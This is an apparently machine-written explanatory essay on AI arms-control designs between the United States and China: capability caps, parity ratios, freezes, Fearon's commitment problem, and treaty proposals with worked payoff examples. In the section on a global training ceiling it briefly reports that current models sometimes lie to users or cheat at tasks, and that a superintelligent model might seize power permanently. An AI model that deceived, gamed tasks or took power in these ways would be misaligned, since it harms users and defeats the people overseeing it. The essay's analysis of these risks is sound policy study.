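# Capability caps, parity ratios and freezes to prevent an AI power shift

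## Why an expected power shift is dangerous, and what limits could do about it

Capability caps, parity ratios and freezes are three kinds of agreement rival states could make to limit how much advanced artificial intelligence (AI) they build, or how unequally they build it. The idea comes from arms control. Naval treaties between 1922 and 1936 set ratios between the great powers' battle fleets, and a series of treaties between 1972 and 2026 capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Discussion of similar limits for AI usually centres on the United States, which is ahead, and China, which is behind. Here, "leader" means whichever state is ahead and "follower" means whichever is behind.

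One reason people want limits on AI is the fear that systems will escape their operators' control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which proposes tamper-proof security devices around AI chips, lists that danger separately from threats to the balance of power. A power shift, here one caused by a lead in advanced AI, is a change in what each side could win by force or pressure. The distinction is useful because such a shift would be a problem even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

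### Why sensible governments sometimes fight

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, and leaders know this before they start. Some division of whatever is in dispute should therefore leave each side better off than the gamble of fighting for it, and two clear-headed governments ought to find that division. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks what could stop even rational leaders from settling. Fearon, a political scientist, did not deny that leaders can be foolish, or that other people usually suffer the consequences of their wars, but he thought two answers to his question held up best.

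One cause of war is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff about them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army could fight. Japan's leaders could not just announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

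The other is the commitment problem, which can arise even when both governments know exactly how strong each is today, how strong each will be in a few years, and that neither enjoys war. The state that is about to grow stronger can offer generous terms now, but it cannot bind itself to keep offering them. No court or police force can enforce its promise, and once it is stronger it can demand more and get it. The other state can see this coming, so it has to choose between fighting at today's odds and living under whatever terms its rival sets later.

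In Fearon's account, a declining state in this position fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it expects no attack. He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to extract large concessions from it.

Fearon's longer case is Germany in 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and, like the Austrians, feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have been glad to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and Fearon concludes only that fear of Russian growth, along with other causes, made them readier to risk war.

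*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in the balance of power causes bargaining to break down in several situations that Fearon had treated separately. These include a rival's growth, a large advantage to whoever strikes first, and disputes over land that itself confers military strength, such as the Golan Heights. The same mechanism appears in other scholars' models of coups and civil wars.

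### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative and come from neither article. They simplify Powell's version, in which war destroys a fraction of the prize, by assuming that each side loses a fixed amount.

Suppose two states divide a prize, such as land, trade or influence, that is worth 1 in every period. Both value next period's prize at 0.9 of this one's, the one after at 0.81, and so on, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war decides who gets the entire prize from now on, and each side loses 0.1 in every period from the fighting, win or lose. The state about to decline would win today with probability 0.7, so war is worth (0.7 − 0.1) × 10 = 6 to it and (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2 to its rival. Together they would lose 2 out of 10. If both could be sure of keeping to a permanent split of 0.7 and 0.3, they would get 7 and 3, and both would prefer that to fighting.

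Now suppose the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 next period and stays there. From then on, war is worth 6 to the rival, so it will accept no settlement worth less. That leaves the declining state at most 4 of the 10, which is worth 3.6 today because it arrives a period late. The most the rival can add is the whole of this period's prize, which is worth 1. Peace therefore brings the declining state at most 4.6, while war now brings it 6, so it fights.

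| Outcome | Declining state | Rising rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Permanent 0.7 / 0.3 split, if the rival could bind itself | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Best peace the rival can credibly offer | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10 |

Even 4.6 is a generous estimate of what peace is worth to the declining state, because it assumes the rival will later take only what it could have won by fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and raises them until the declining state is barely willing to accept them. With these numbers, the declining state would be left with 2 from next period onward, and peace would be worth 2.8 to it.

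Powell states the general condition in one line. Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2, write M for what a state can secure by fighting, B for the value of the whole stream and δ for the discount. Bargaining fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − (M₁(t) + M₂(t)).

The left side is the growth in what the rising state can take by force, and the right side is what the two states save by keeping the peace. In the example, the growth is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 and the saving is 10 − 8 = 2.

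Fairly small changes to the figures undo the result, which shows that the danger depends on the size and speed of the shift and on the cost of fighting. If the rival's chance had risen only to 0.54, peace could have matched war. If it had climbed to 0.7 in four equal steps, one a period, a rival that gave up the entire prize until the last step could have offered 6.06 in all, slightly more than war is worth. If fighting cost each side more than about 0.17 a period, the declining state would do better to accept its decline.

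### How AI could move the odds

Powell mentions differing rates of economic growth as one source of shifting power. Growth usually gives other states years to adjust, but AI might not. Petrie and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A state with somewhat better systems would then improve them faster than its rivals could improve theirs, which could turn a modest lead into a massive one. Petrie and colleagues add that this prospect could push rival states to take military action to prevent it. In April 2025, they called all the risks they discussed speculative to varying degrees.

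Research speed would affect the balance of power through what it produced, for example in cyber operations. A state whose systems find software weaknesses faster than its rival can repair them could get into the networks that the rival's army, banks and power grid depend on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already argues for American superiority partly on these grounds. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he calls the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberspace.

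AI could also shift military power directly. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists military uses that include intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, vehicles that manoeuvre and find targets on their own, and routine office work. Few of these would decide a war alone, but a state that was better at all of them at once would be a stronger opponent. It could use that advantage as leverage without fighting, as with Iraq's oil.

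In the model, the AI leader is the rising state even though it is already ahead, because its odds of winning a war improve as its lead grows. It gains by waiting, so it has every reason to avoid conflict in the meantime. The follower's odds will never be better than they are now, which gives it a motive to act early even if it is no more aggressive than the leader. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning in this way to the period before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and argues that the risk of war during that period is significant.

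A leader that expects the follower to overtake it is also a declining state, with the same motive. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported the Treasury Secretary's view in June 2026. A government that holds that view has some of the declining state's fears while it is still ahead.

The strongest reason to doubt that this reasoning applies to the United States and China is how destructive a war between them could be. Both have nuclear weapons, and each side's losses could far exceed the 0.17 a period at which peace returns in the example. This objection is weaker for less destructive acts of force, such as sabotage of a data centre, because the attacker might hope to keep the fight small.

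The size of the shift that would make fighting worthwhile also depends on the starting odds. The declining state in the example would win today with probability 0.7, but a follower in AI may have much worse odds. By the same calculation, a follower with an even chance today would gain from fighting only if the leader's chance were going to rise from 0.5 to about 0.77. If the follower's chance is 0.4, the leader's must reach about 0.88. A follower that is already weaker will therefore fight only if it expects its rival to become almost certain to win. The more dramatic forecasts of superintelligence describe a shift roughly that large, but the more modest ones do not.

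The model also lets the follower only fight or submit, whereas a real follower can try to catch up. Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne, that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to it while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. And the model assumes that everyone knows the future odds, which nobody does for AI. War on the Rocks cites deep uncertainty about AI's military value as a reason for great powers to refuse constraints on it. That uncertainty should also make a government hesitate to start a war over a leap that may never come, but it could equally lead a frightened government to overrate the leap. The theory does not predict which effect would be stronger.

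So the commitment problem is better understood as a pressure toward war than as a prediction of war. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives seldom cause wars alone. They make governments more willing to gamble in a crisis that started for some other reason, and such a crisis between the United States and China is not hard to imagine.

### Caps, ratios and freezes

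A state's promise to behave well later is worthless if it will be too strong by then for anyone to enforce the promise. Fearon argued that this problem eases if states can *reliably* transfer or restrict the sources of their strength. A rising state can then gain by limiting its own new strength, because it thereby avoids an attack. This idea underlies proposals for limiting AI between rivals. Fearon's precedent is the practice of "compensation" in classical European diplomacy, in which other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make matching gains, and sometimes it did.

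An agreement to limit AI would work on the same principle, replacing a promise about future demands with a restriction on present capacity. In the example, it would have to hold the rival's chance of winning to about 0.54. Such an agreement can take several forms, which people often confuse. Suppose a leading state owns 10 million AI chips and a follower owns 2 million.

A cap is an agreed upper limit on a quantity. For example, two states could agree that neither may train any single model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Under this cap, the leader keeps its 10 million chips and can train more models at the limit than the follower can, but neither state may train a larger one.

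A parity ratio is an agreed proportion between the two states' capacities, and despite the name it need not be one to one. For example, the leader may be allowed two chips for every one the follower owns. If the leader has 10 million chips, the follower could increase its stock to 5 million, or the leader could scrap some of its own to reach the ratio.

Under a freeze, both states stop adding to a capacity. For example, neither state installs another chip, and they stay at 10 million and 2 million. A freeze can also apply to what models can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states might one day want to give each other temporary guarantees that they will build no model more capable than those that already exist. Their reason is the risk of losing control of the systems, but the same pledge would also halt a race, with the leader still ahead.

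The drafters of such an agreement have to decide what to count. The 10²⁶ FLOP cap limits *training compute*, the total FLOP used to train one model. The ratio and the freeze apply to *installed compute*, all the AI chips a state or firm can use to train models, run experiments or run finished models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 as the unit.

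A cap on the number of chips a state owns does not rule out a large model, because ten thousand chips can in principle complete the same training run as a hundred thousand if they run ten times as long. And if only training compute is capped, a state can still buy more chips and run more copies of the models it has. A state with five times its rival's installed compute could have five times as many AI systems working on research or breaking into foreign networks, even if none of them was better than the rival's.

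*Algorithmic progress* complicates both measures, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. If researchers halve the FLOP needed for a certain level of ability, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP permits what used to take 2 × 10²⁶, even though the treaty has not changed and nobody has broken it. The worked example depends on the chances of winning, 0.3 and 0.7, which inspectors cannot measure. They can hope to count chips and perhaps FLOP, but one of the main disagreements between supporters and opponents of limits is how closely these counts track the chances of winning.

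By late November 2026 the United States and China had announced no agreement that would limit AI capacity in any of these ways. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, President Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story. Bessent described a further understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. It restricts how the two militaries may use their AI systems, but not the number or power of those systems. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

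The dialogue that the US and Chinese governments agreed on in September covers model testing and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). War on the Rocks, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, judged that these steps would not alter the balance of AI power between the two countries and did not amount to arms control. Such exchanges may help with private information, because they give each government a better idea of what the other has and intends, but they do much less about a power shift that both already expect.

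## The case for an agreed balance between rivals

Talks that only exchange information don't prevent an expected power shift, so supporters of an agreed balance want rival states to bargain over the shift itself. The best reason to think they can comes from a puzzle in political science about the commitment problem. If both governments can see that one state's growth will lead to a war that leaves both worse off, why doesn't the rising state give up some of that growth?

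### Bargaining over power itself

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two states that share a territory over two periods. In the usual version of this model, they can negotiate only over how much land each holds, and a large enough jump in one side's strength brings war. Chadefaux lets each offer also divide a stock of military resources, and that division sets each side's chance of winning in the next period.

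With that addition, war never happens in the model, however large or fast the shift would be. The rising state can give up enough resources now that it will be too weak to demand much more later, so its rival has no reason to strike. Chadefaux concludes that a power shift between two states cannot by itself explain a war, and that something must also have made bargaining over power impossible or not worthwhile.

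He argues that states have often bargained this way. In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister Choiseul adopted a parity ratio without a treaty, choosing to rebuild the navy to only two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke a preventive attack. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which could fine members and would notice early if one began to rearm. The second case is weaker support than it looks, because West Germany had no army in 1951 and Allied troops were still stationed there.

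Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied a harder case, in which the disputed object is itself a source of strength. In each period, one state demands a division of the land and the other accepts or fights. The land each state holds now determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. Fearon found that the weaker state does not fight over the first concession, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. This result holds if neither government likes gambling for its own sake, the land can be divided as finely as they wish, and the chance of winning changes smoothly with the amount of land held. Under these conditions, there is always some demand small enough to be worth accepting.

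That peace can be bleak for the state facing the demands. In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. With the war costs and discounting of the earlier worked example, the state making the demands then takes another 0.01 of the prize every period until nothing is left. If small gains in resources greatly improve the odds of winning, which Fearon calls offence dominance, the state that starts out weaker shrinks to almost nothing. If the odds respond only weakly, the division drifts towards rough equality and stays there. An agreed balance in AI would be much sturdier under a weak response, because a state could fall somewhat behind its agreed ratio without losing much. The feedback from AI to AI research points towards offence dominance, though nobody has measured how strongly.

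### Where the argument breaks down

Fearon's smoothness condition matters most for AI. His example of a jump is a river halfway between two capital cities. Each state can defend itself well while it holds its own bank but faces conquest if it loses that bank, so it may fight over a strip of land that would otherwise not be worth a war. Another example, from Chadefaux, is a state's first nuclear weapon. A rising state facing such a jump can only concede too much, which makes it the frightened party, or too little, which fails to prevent the war. AI systems that could do AI research without people might be such a jump, and a limit set just above that level would be little better than no limit.

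Chadefaux found other conditions under which war could return. Military resources, such as money, may also be wealth, and he suggests that China might not slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbours. AI chips have the same double use. When strength and wealth overlap, peace can fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does, because it then refuses the large concession needed today. Chadefaux guesses that the most dangerous pairing is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, assuming autocrats are more patient. China and the United States would fit that pairing in AI if the United States keeps pulling ahead. But he warns that nobody can observe a government's patience directly, so his guess is untested.

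A state that weakens itself to calm one rival also weakens itself against others. In Chadefaux's three-state model, this can make war with the first rival the better choice, although he had to exclude alliances to keep the model simple. Domestic politics can also make concessions difficult. Many in Japan's army and on its political right treated a naval limit as treason, and in 1930 an assassin attacked the prime minister who had signed it. Even a sincere government cannot guarantee that its successor will keep to the schedule.

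Another difficulty is that a state cannot hand back knowledge and skill as it can ships. Chadefaux thinks this is manageable because knowledge and skill mostly multiply material strength, so a state can offset them by reducing that strength. In AI, similarly, a state with better algorithms could offset them by holding fewer chips, provided the parties kept adjusting the number.

### How tight the limit has to be

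In the earlier example, the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today, war is worth 6 to it, and the rival's chance is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose an agreement lets the rival's chance rise only to *q*. From next period the rival could secure 10*q* − 1 by fighting, which leaves at most 11 − 10*q* for the declining state. Discount that by one period, add the whole of this period's prize, and peace is worth up to

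1 + 0.9 × (11 − 10*q*) = 10.9 − 9*q*.

This is at least 6 as long as *q* is no more than about 0.54.

| Rival's chance from next period | Declining state's best peace | Rival's share of that peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (no limit) | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.54 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.40 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| *War today, for comparison* | *6* | *2* |

The rival's chance of winning can grow by four-fifths, and even exceed the other side's, without giving the other side a reason to attack. So the limit need not make the two sides exactly equal or hold the rival at its current level.

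The figure of 0.54 depends on the rival later taking no more than it could have won by fighting. If it instead demands as much as it can, peace is worth only 9.1 − 9*q* and the limit has to be about 0.34, barely above today's 0.3. For a follower that starts at even odds, such demands lower the ceiling on the leader's chance from about 0.77 to 0.57. Negotiators who wanted a loose limit on capacity would therefore also need some understanding about how the stronger side will use its position, which is the kind of promise that limits are supposed to replace.

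The rival also gains from the limit, since it gets about 4 under it and 2 from a war. But if it thinks the declining state will not attack, it expects at least 5.4 from growing freely and has no reason to sign. A leader in AI would make the same calculation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that analysts differ widely on how likely a preventive conflict over AI is, and anyone who thinks it unlikely will see little benefit to the leader in accepting a limit.

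Some experimental evidence suggests that partial limits help. In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the odds shifted towards one player between the stages. The declining players started fewer wars when the shift was smaller. Players in a laboratory risk far less than governments do, but the effect is in the direction the theory predicts.

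### Seven ways to hold a balance

A treaty cannot directly limit a state's chance of winning, so governments need to limit something else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists seven options, which states could combine. It calls them "balance of power guarantees", meaning assurances that AI development will not significantly change the balance among a set of major states. In the table, the gaps for installed compute and shared access are inferred from how those options work, and the other gaps come from the report.

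| Option | What states would do | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training inputs | Limit model size, data or total FLOP | Better algorithms, and spare chips used to run AI researchers |
| Cap on installed compute | Limit the AI chips in data centres, tracking them from the factory | Better algorithms, and better use of each chip |
| Cap on measured capability | Stop at an agreed score on tests of what models can do | How widely each state uses its models |
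| Shared model access | Let other states run the leader's best models | Who builds the next model, and how many chips each state has to run this one |
| Mutual veto | Let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI compute, or block new frontier training | What each side demands for its consent |
| Joint project | Move all frontier development into one international project | Secret projects elsewhere |
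| Limits on military forces | Hold forces near their present size, for example with no mass building of drones | Cyber operations, strategy and persuasion, which may need no new weapons |

The two caps on computing power work better together, because a cap on installed compute leaves fewer spare chips for finding algorithms that would make the next capped model stronger. A cap on capability would come closest to limiting what matters, but it needs tests that a determined developer cannot cheat, and Aarne and Petrie consider such tests very hard to build.

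Shared access would rely on chips with tamper-proof security devices. The follower could run the leader's model privately on its own chips but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. The leader could charge a market price for access. This would equalize what the two sides can do with today's model, but the follower would still depend on the leader for the next one.

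Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use a veto often. Its purpose is to give the follower enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share. But a state can also use its veto for other ends. Discussing the related question of who should approve updates to the chips' software, they warn that two of three blocs could hold the whole system hostage to extract concessions from the third.

None of these limits would hold completely. The worked example suggests that an imperfect limit can still be enough, as long as AI doesn't cause a sudden jump in strength and the leader doesn't use every advantage it still has.

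### Why leaders and followers want different guarantees

Aarne and Petrie accept that balance guarantees are demanding for a leading state, which must either hold back a valuable technology or share it. A leading state would much rather offer what they call a sovereignty guarantee, an assurance that its AI will not threaten other states' independence even if that state becomes far richer and more advanced. It might promise not to develop technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents, such as very advanced missile defence, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons.

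A follower has good reason to refuse a sovereignty guarantee, which restricts how the leader uses its strength but lets that strength grow. The parties can only forbid technologies that they can foresee, and by the time an unforeseen one appears, the follower may be too far behind to have much bargaining power. Because of this commitment problem, Aarne and Petrie expect the follower to press early, while it still has military and economic leverage, for a balance guarantee, which restricts the leader's strength itself.

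Patell and Guest, who study ways for the United States to make such assurances credible, describe two obstacles. A public promise binds a government only if the losses from breaking it would exceed the gains, and the gains from powerful AI could be enormous. A government's intentions can also change, especially once it is close to dominance. But they think real followers may be easier to reassure than the theory implies, because they may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy a rival.

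In the example, a state with a 0.3 chance of winning today gets a payoff of only 2 from war, so a dependable floor of about 0.11 of the prize in every later period would keep it at peace. A state with a 0.7 chance would need a floor of about 0.56. A sovereignty guarantee could therefore keep a much weaker rival at peace while conceding little, if the rival believed it.

### Would an agreement hold?

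Aarne and Petrie also ask whether two powers that had made a broad agreement on AI would keep it. In their model each side either complies or cheats in secret, and once one side detects cheating, both race without limits. They use four quantities:

- U(C), the value of the agreement to each side, set at 1.
- U(W), the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom), the chance that an open race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as loss of control of AI or a destructive war.
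- P(W | D), the chance that the side that cheats first wins the race.

Losing counts as 0, the same as catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

If the value of winning, U(W), is 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe, P(doom), is 0.1, a cheater would need a better than 0.74 chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think a good inspection system would catch violations before a cheater's chances got that high. The conclusion depends only partly on the risk of catastrophe, since the threshold is still 0.67 when P(doom) is zero.

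The threshold is much more sensitive to U(W). They chose 1.5 as a compromise, and say that a state which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) somewhere between 2 and 10. At 2, the threshold drops to 0.56. At 3, it is 0.37, and a state does better by cheating even when the other side detects it immediately and the race is evenly matched.

Aarne and Petrie write that no state would cheat, whatever its odds, if P(doom) exceeded 1/U(W). This does not follow from the inequality, which gives a bound of 1 − 1/U(W). For a U(W) of 1.5, the bound is one-third, not two-thirds. The same inequality determines whether a leader would join in the first place. They suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race still might, given plausible values. With U(W) at 1.5, it would join only if P(doom) were above about 17%. At 10%, racing would be worth 1.08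 to the leader, compared with 1 for joining, so it would stay out unless the follower offered concessions worth more than 0.08.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as no better than catastrophe. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. Including only two players also makes the agreement look better than it is. A third state that kept building outside the agreement would make it less valuable to both members, and if the agreement's value fell from 1 to 0.9, the threshold would be 0.67.

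A bigger weakness is that the model allows only full compliance or total collapse, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that a finer model would overturn their findings. If one side discovers a small violation and abandons the agreement, it can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, in an even race. It would do better to tolerate any cheating that leaves the agreement worth more than that. A careful cheater could exploit this one small step at a time, much as the state making demands does in Fearon's model. The agreement would need smaller penalties for smaller violations, such as a right to match them.

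### Holding the balance by threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a balance that would need no treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), major powers deter each other from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. They compare it to nuclear deterrence and say they are not advocating attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what this requires: red lines that rivals can monitor, the ability and will to sabotage, and AI projects secure enough to keep out non-state groups but open enough for rival states to watch and damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary, and that some actor may always fail to understand the threat. Several years of MAIM might also make misaligned AI, meaning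 systems with goals their makers did not intend, more likely. The paper also notes that an open race would raise the risk of escalation too, and that deterrence could buy time to solve technical safety problems.

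## The case for one low ceiling on AI training for every state

Deterrence by threat of sabotage might allow time to solve the technical problems of keeping AI under control. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, want a treaty that would allow much more time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft under which every state would stop training AI models above the same low limit, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and monitor each other. Its main purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to control it, and a steadier balance between the two countries would be a side benefit.

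### Why loss of control comes first

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they doubt that developers will learn to control such a system before they build one. Automated training produces a model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers, and nobody can reliably read the model's goals from them. Current models sometimes lie to users or cheat at tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Developers can correct such faults in a weak model after they appear, but a superintelligent model might take power permanently before anyone could correct it.

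Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. That is far from certain, but Scher and colleagues point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. Because one project anywhere could endanger everyone, Scher and colleagues want a limit that applies to all states.

A 10% risk of catastrophe would not persuade every leading state to join. It was too low to persuade the leader in Aarne and Petrie's example, but they scored catastrophe no lower than defeat. On their scale, defeat is 0 and the agreement is 1. If that leader rated catastrophe below −0.8, a 10% risk would be enough to make it join. Extinction could easily deserve a lower score.

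Scher and colleagues also say a halt would reduce the danger of AI undermining nuclear deterrence and so rewarding a first strike. They therefore expect support from governments that do not worry about losing control of AI. They do not work out how much their treaty would stabilize the balance between the United States and China, which would depend on which inequalities between the two countries it left in place.

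### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), describes the higher figure as around the size of ChatGPT and far above what most AI development needs. The treaty would exempt one international laboratory from the ban, so that any further advances would belong to all members. Miotti envisioned a national cap in one major country first, and then a treaty that most of the big AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, but this did not happen.

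The two drafts differ most on models that already exist. Miotti's draft would have banned the possession and use of any system above the ceiling, so a leader would have had to give up its best models. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had put many of them online for anyone to download. Their draft lets people keep running these models. It also exempts no laboratory, though they suggest that a single, globally monitored AI project might be one condition for ending the halt.

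### How the limits would work

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting training compute instead, because inspectors can count it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also choose to limit compute in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a related plan for a "pause button" on large training runs, because they argue that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of.

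| Activity | Quantity | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it first, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
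| Holding AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research on stronger general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, or better AI chips | Any | Banned or monitored |

These numbers are presented as best guesses. The ceiling is slightly below the training compute of models close to the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to leave a margin for better methods. The chip limit matches the training limits, since sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few individuals own that many, and anyone who hid sixteen would need years to train a banned model on them.

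The 10²³ limit deals with the older models. No treaty could stop people from running a model they had already downloaded, but states could stop developers from improving it with a lot of further training.

Restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike them but see no alternative, because better methods would otherwise produce stronger models under the same ceiling. A technical body would sort sensitive research into prohibited and monitored classes, while work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are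 critical to the most advanced models.

### Who would decide and who would enforce

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's proposals. Other states could join the treaty, attend conferences and suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect once the Council members agreed on it. The draft therefore gives the two strongest AI powers equal authority over each other and a great deal over other states.

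States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them without special approval. If a state or company worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A state taking such action would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

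These powers would be hardest to use against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. Each side would then have to rely on its own intelligence work and the right of any member to act on credible evidence. The agreement would give both governments much more information than a balance kept by threats alone, but between them it would still depend partly on threats. The promise not to retaliate is also weak, since nothing would hold a nuclear power to it after an attack on its territory.

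The authors don't expect states to adopt all this at once, and they sketch one possible sequence:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to share information.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems, and warn each other of large training runs.
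3. They negotiate the limits and test the means of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as misuse and concentrated power.
6. They develop superintelligence safely.

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue about model testing and serious incidents, which resembles parts of the first two steps. The commitments that would restrain either country's AI development start at the third step.

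### Equal rules, unequal holdings

A ceiling this low would bring states close to parity in the new models they could train. By one estimate, a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents could train a model at the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, so a few dozen chips more or less would not matter, and a rival with a hundred thousand chips could not train a larger model. If the limit were 10²⁶, the same data centre would need more than three years, and only states with far more chips could use the whole allowance.

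A low ceiling also shortens the time a state needs for breakout, which means breaking or leaving the agreement and building past its limits before others can respond. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting states keep their chips shortens the warning time, but accept this to keep today's AI in use.

Existing models would stay unequal. A state that already had a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep running it, while a state without one could not lawfully train its equal. Scher and colleagues list as one drawback of the plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but the United States would mainly give up the chance to extend that lead. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under a joint halt, that company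 would have to stop too.

Installed compute would also stay unequal. Owners would keep their chips, under inspection, and use them to run permitted models, so a leading state with more chips could still run more copies. Trade might narrow the gap, since chip sales between members would normally be approved, and China could buy American chips if it wanted them. But either Council member could block a sale of chip-making equipment, and research on better chips would be restricted for both.

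The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacement and modest growth. That would stop the gap from widening, but it would need American consent, so a follower that feared being outnumbered by the leader's running models would have no firm assurance. The treaty would remove the fear of a sudden leap in the capability of the leader's models, but leave slower changes in their number to later negotiation.

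A ceiling on training could plausibly keep the shift in power small enough for peace to hold, as long as the models already in use are not decisive. If they are, the number of chips running them matters much more, and the ceiling does little to limit that number.

### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would become willing to agree, and that early steps require little sacrifice in the meantime. The first claim is weaker. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. Most of these well-informed people gave a lower figure, so better information may not persuade governments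 to agree.

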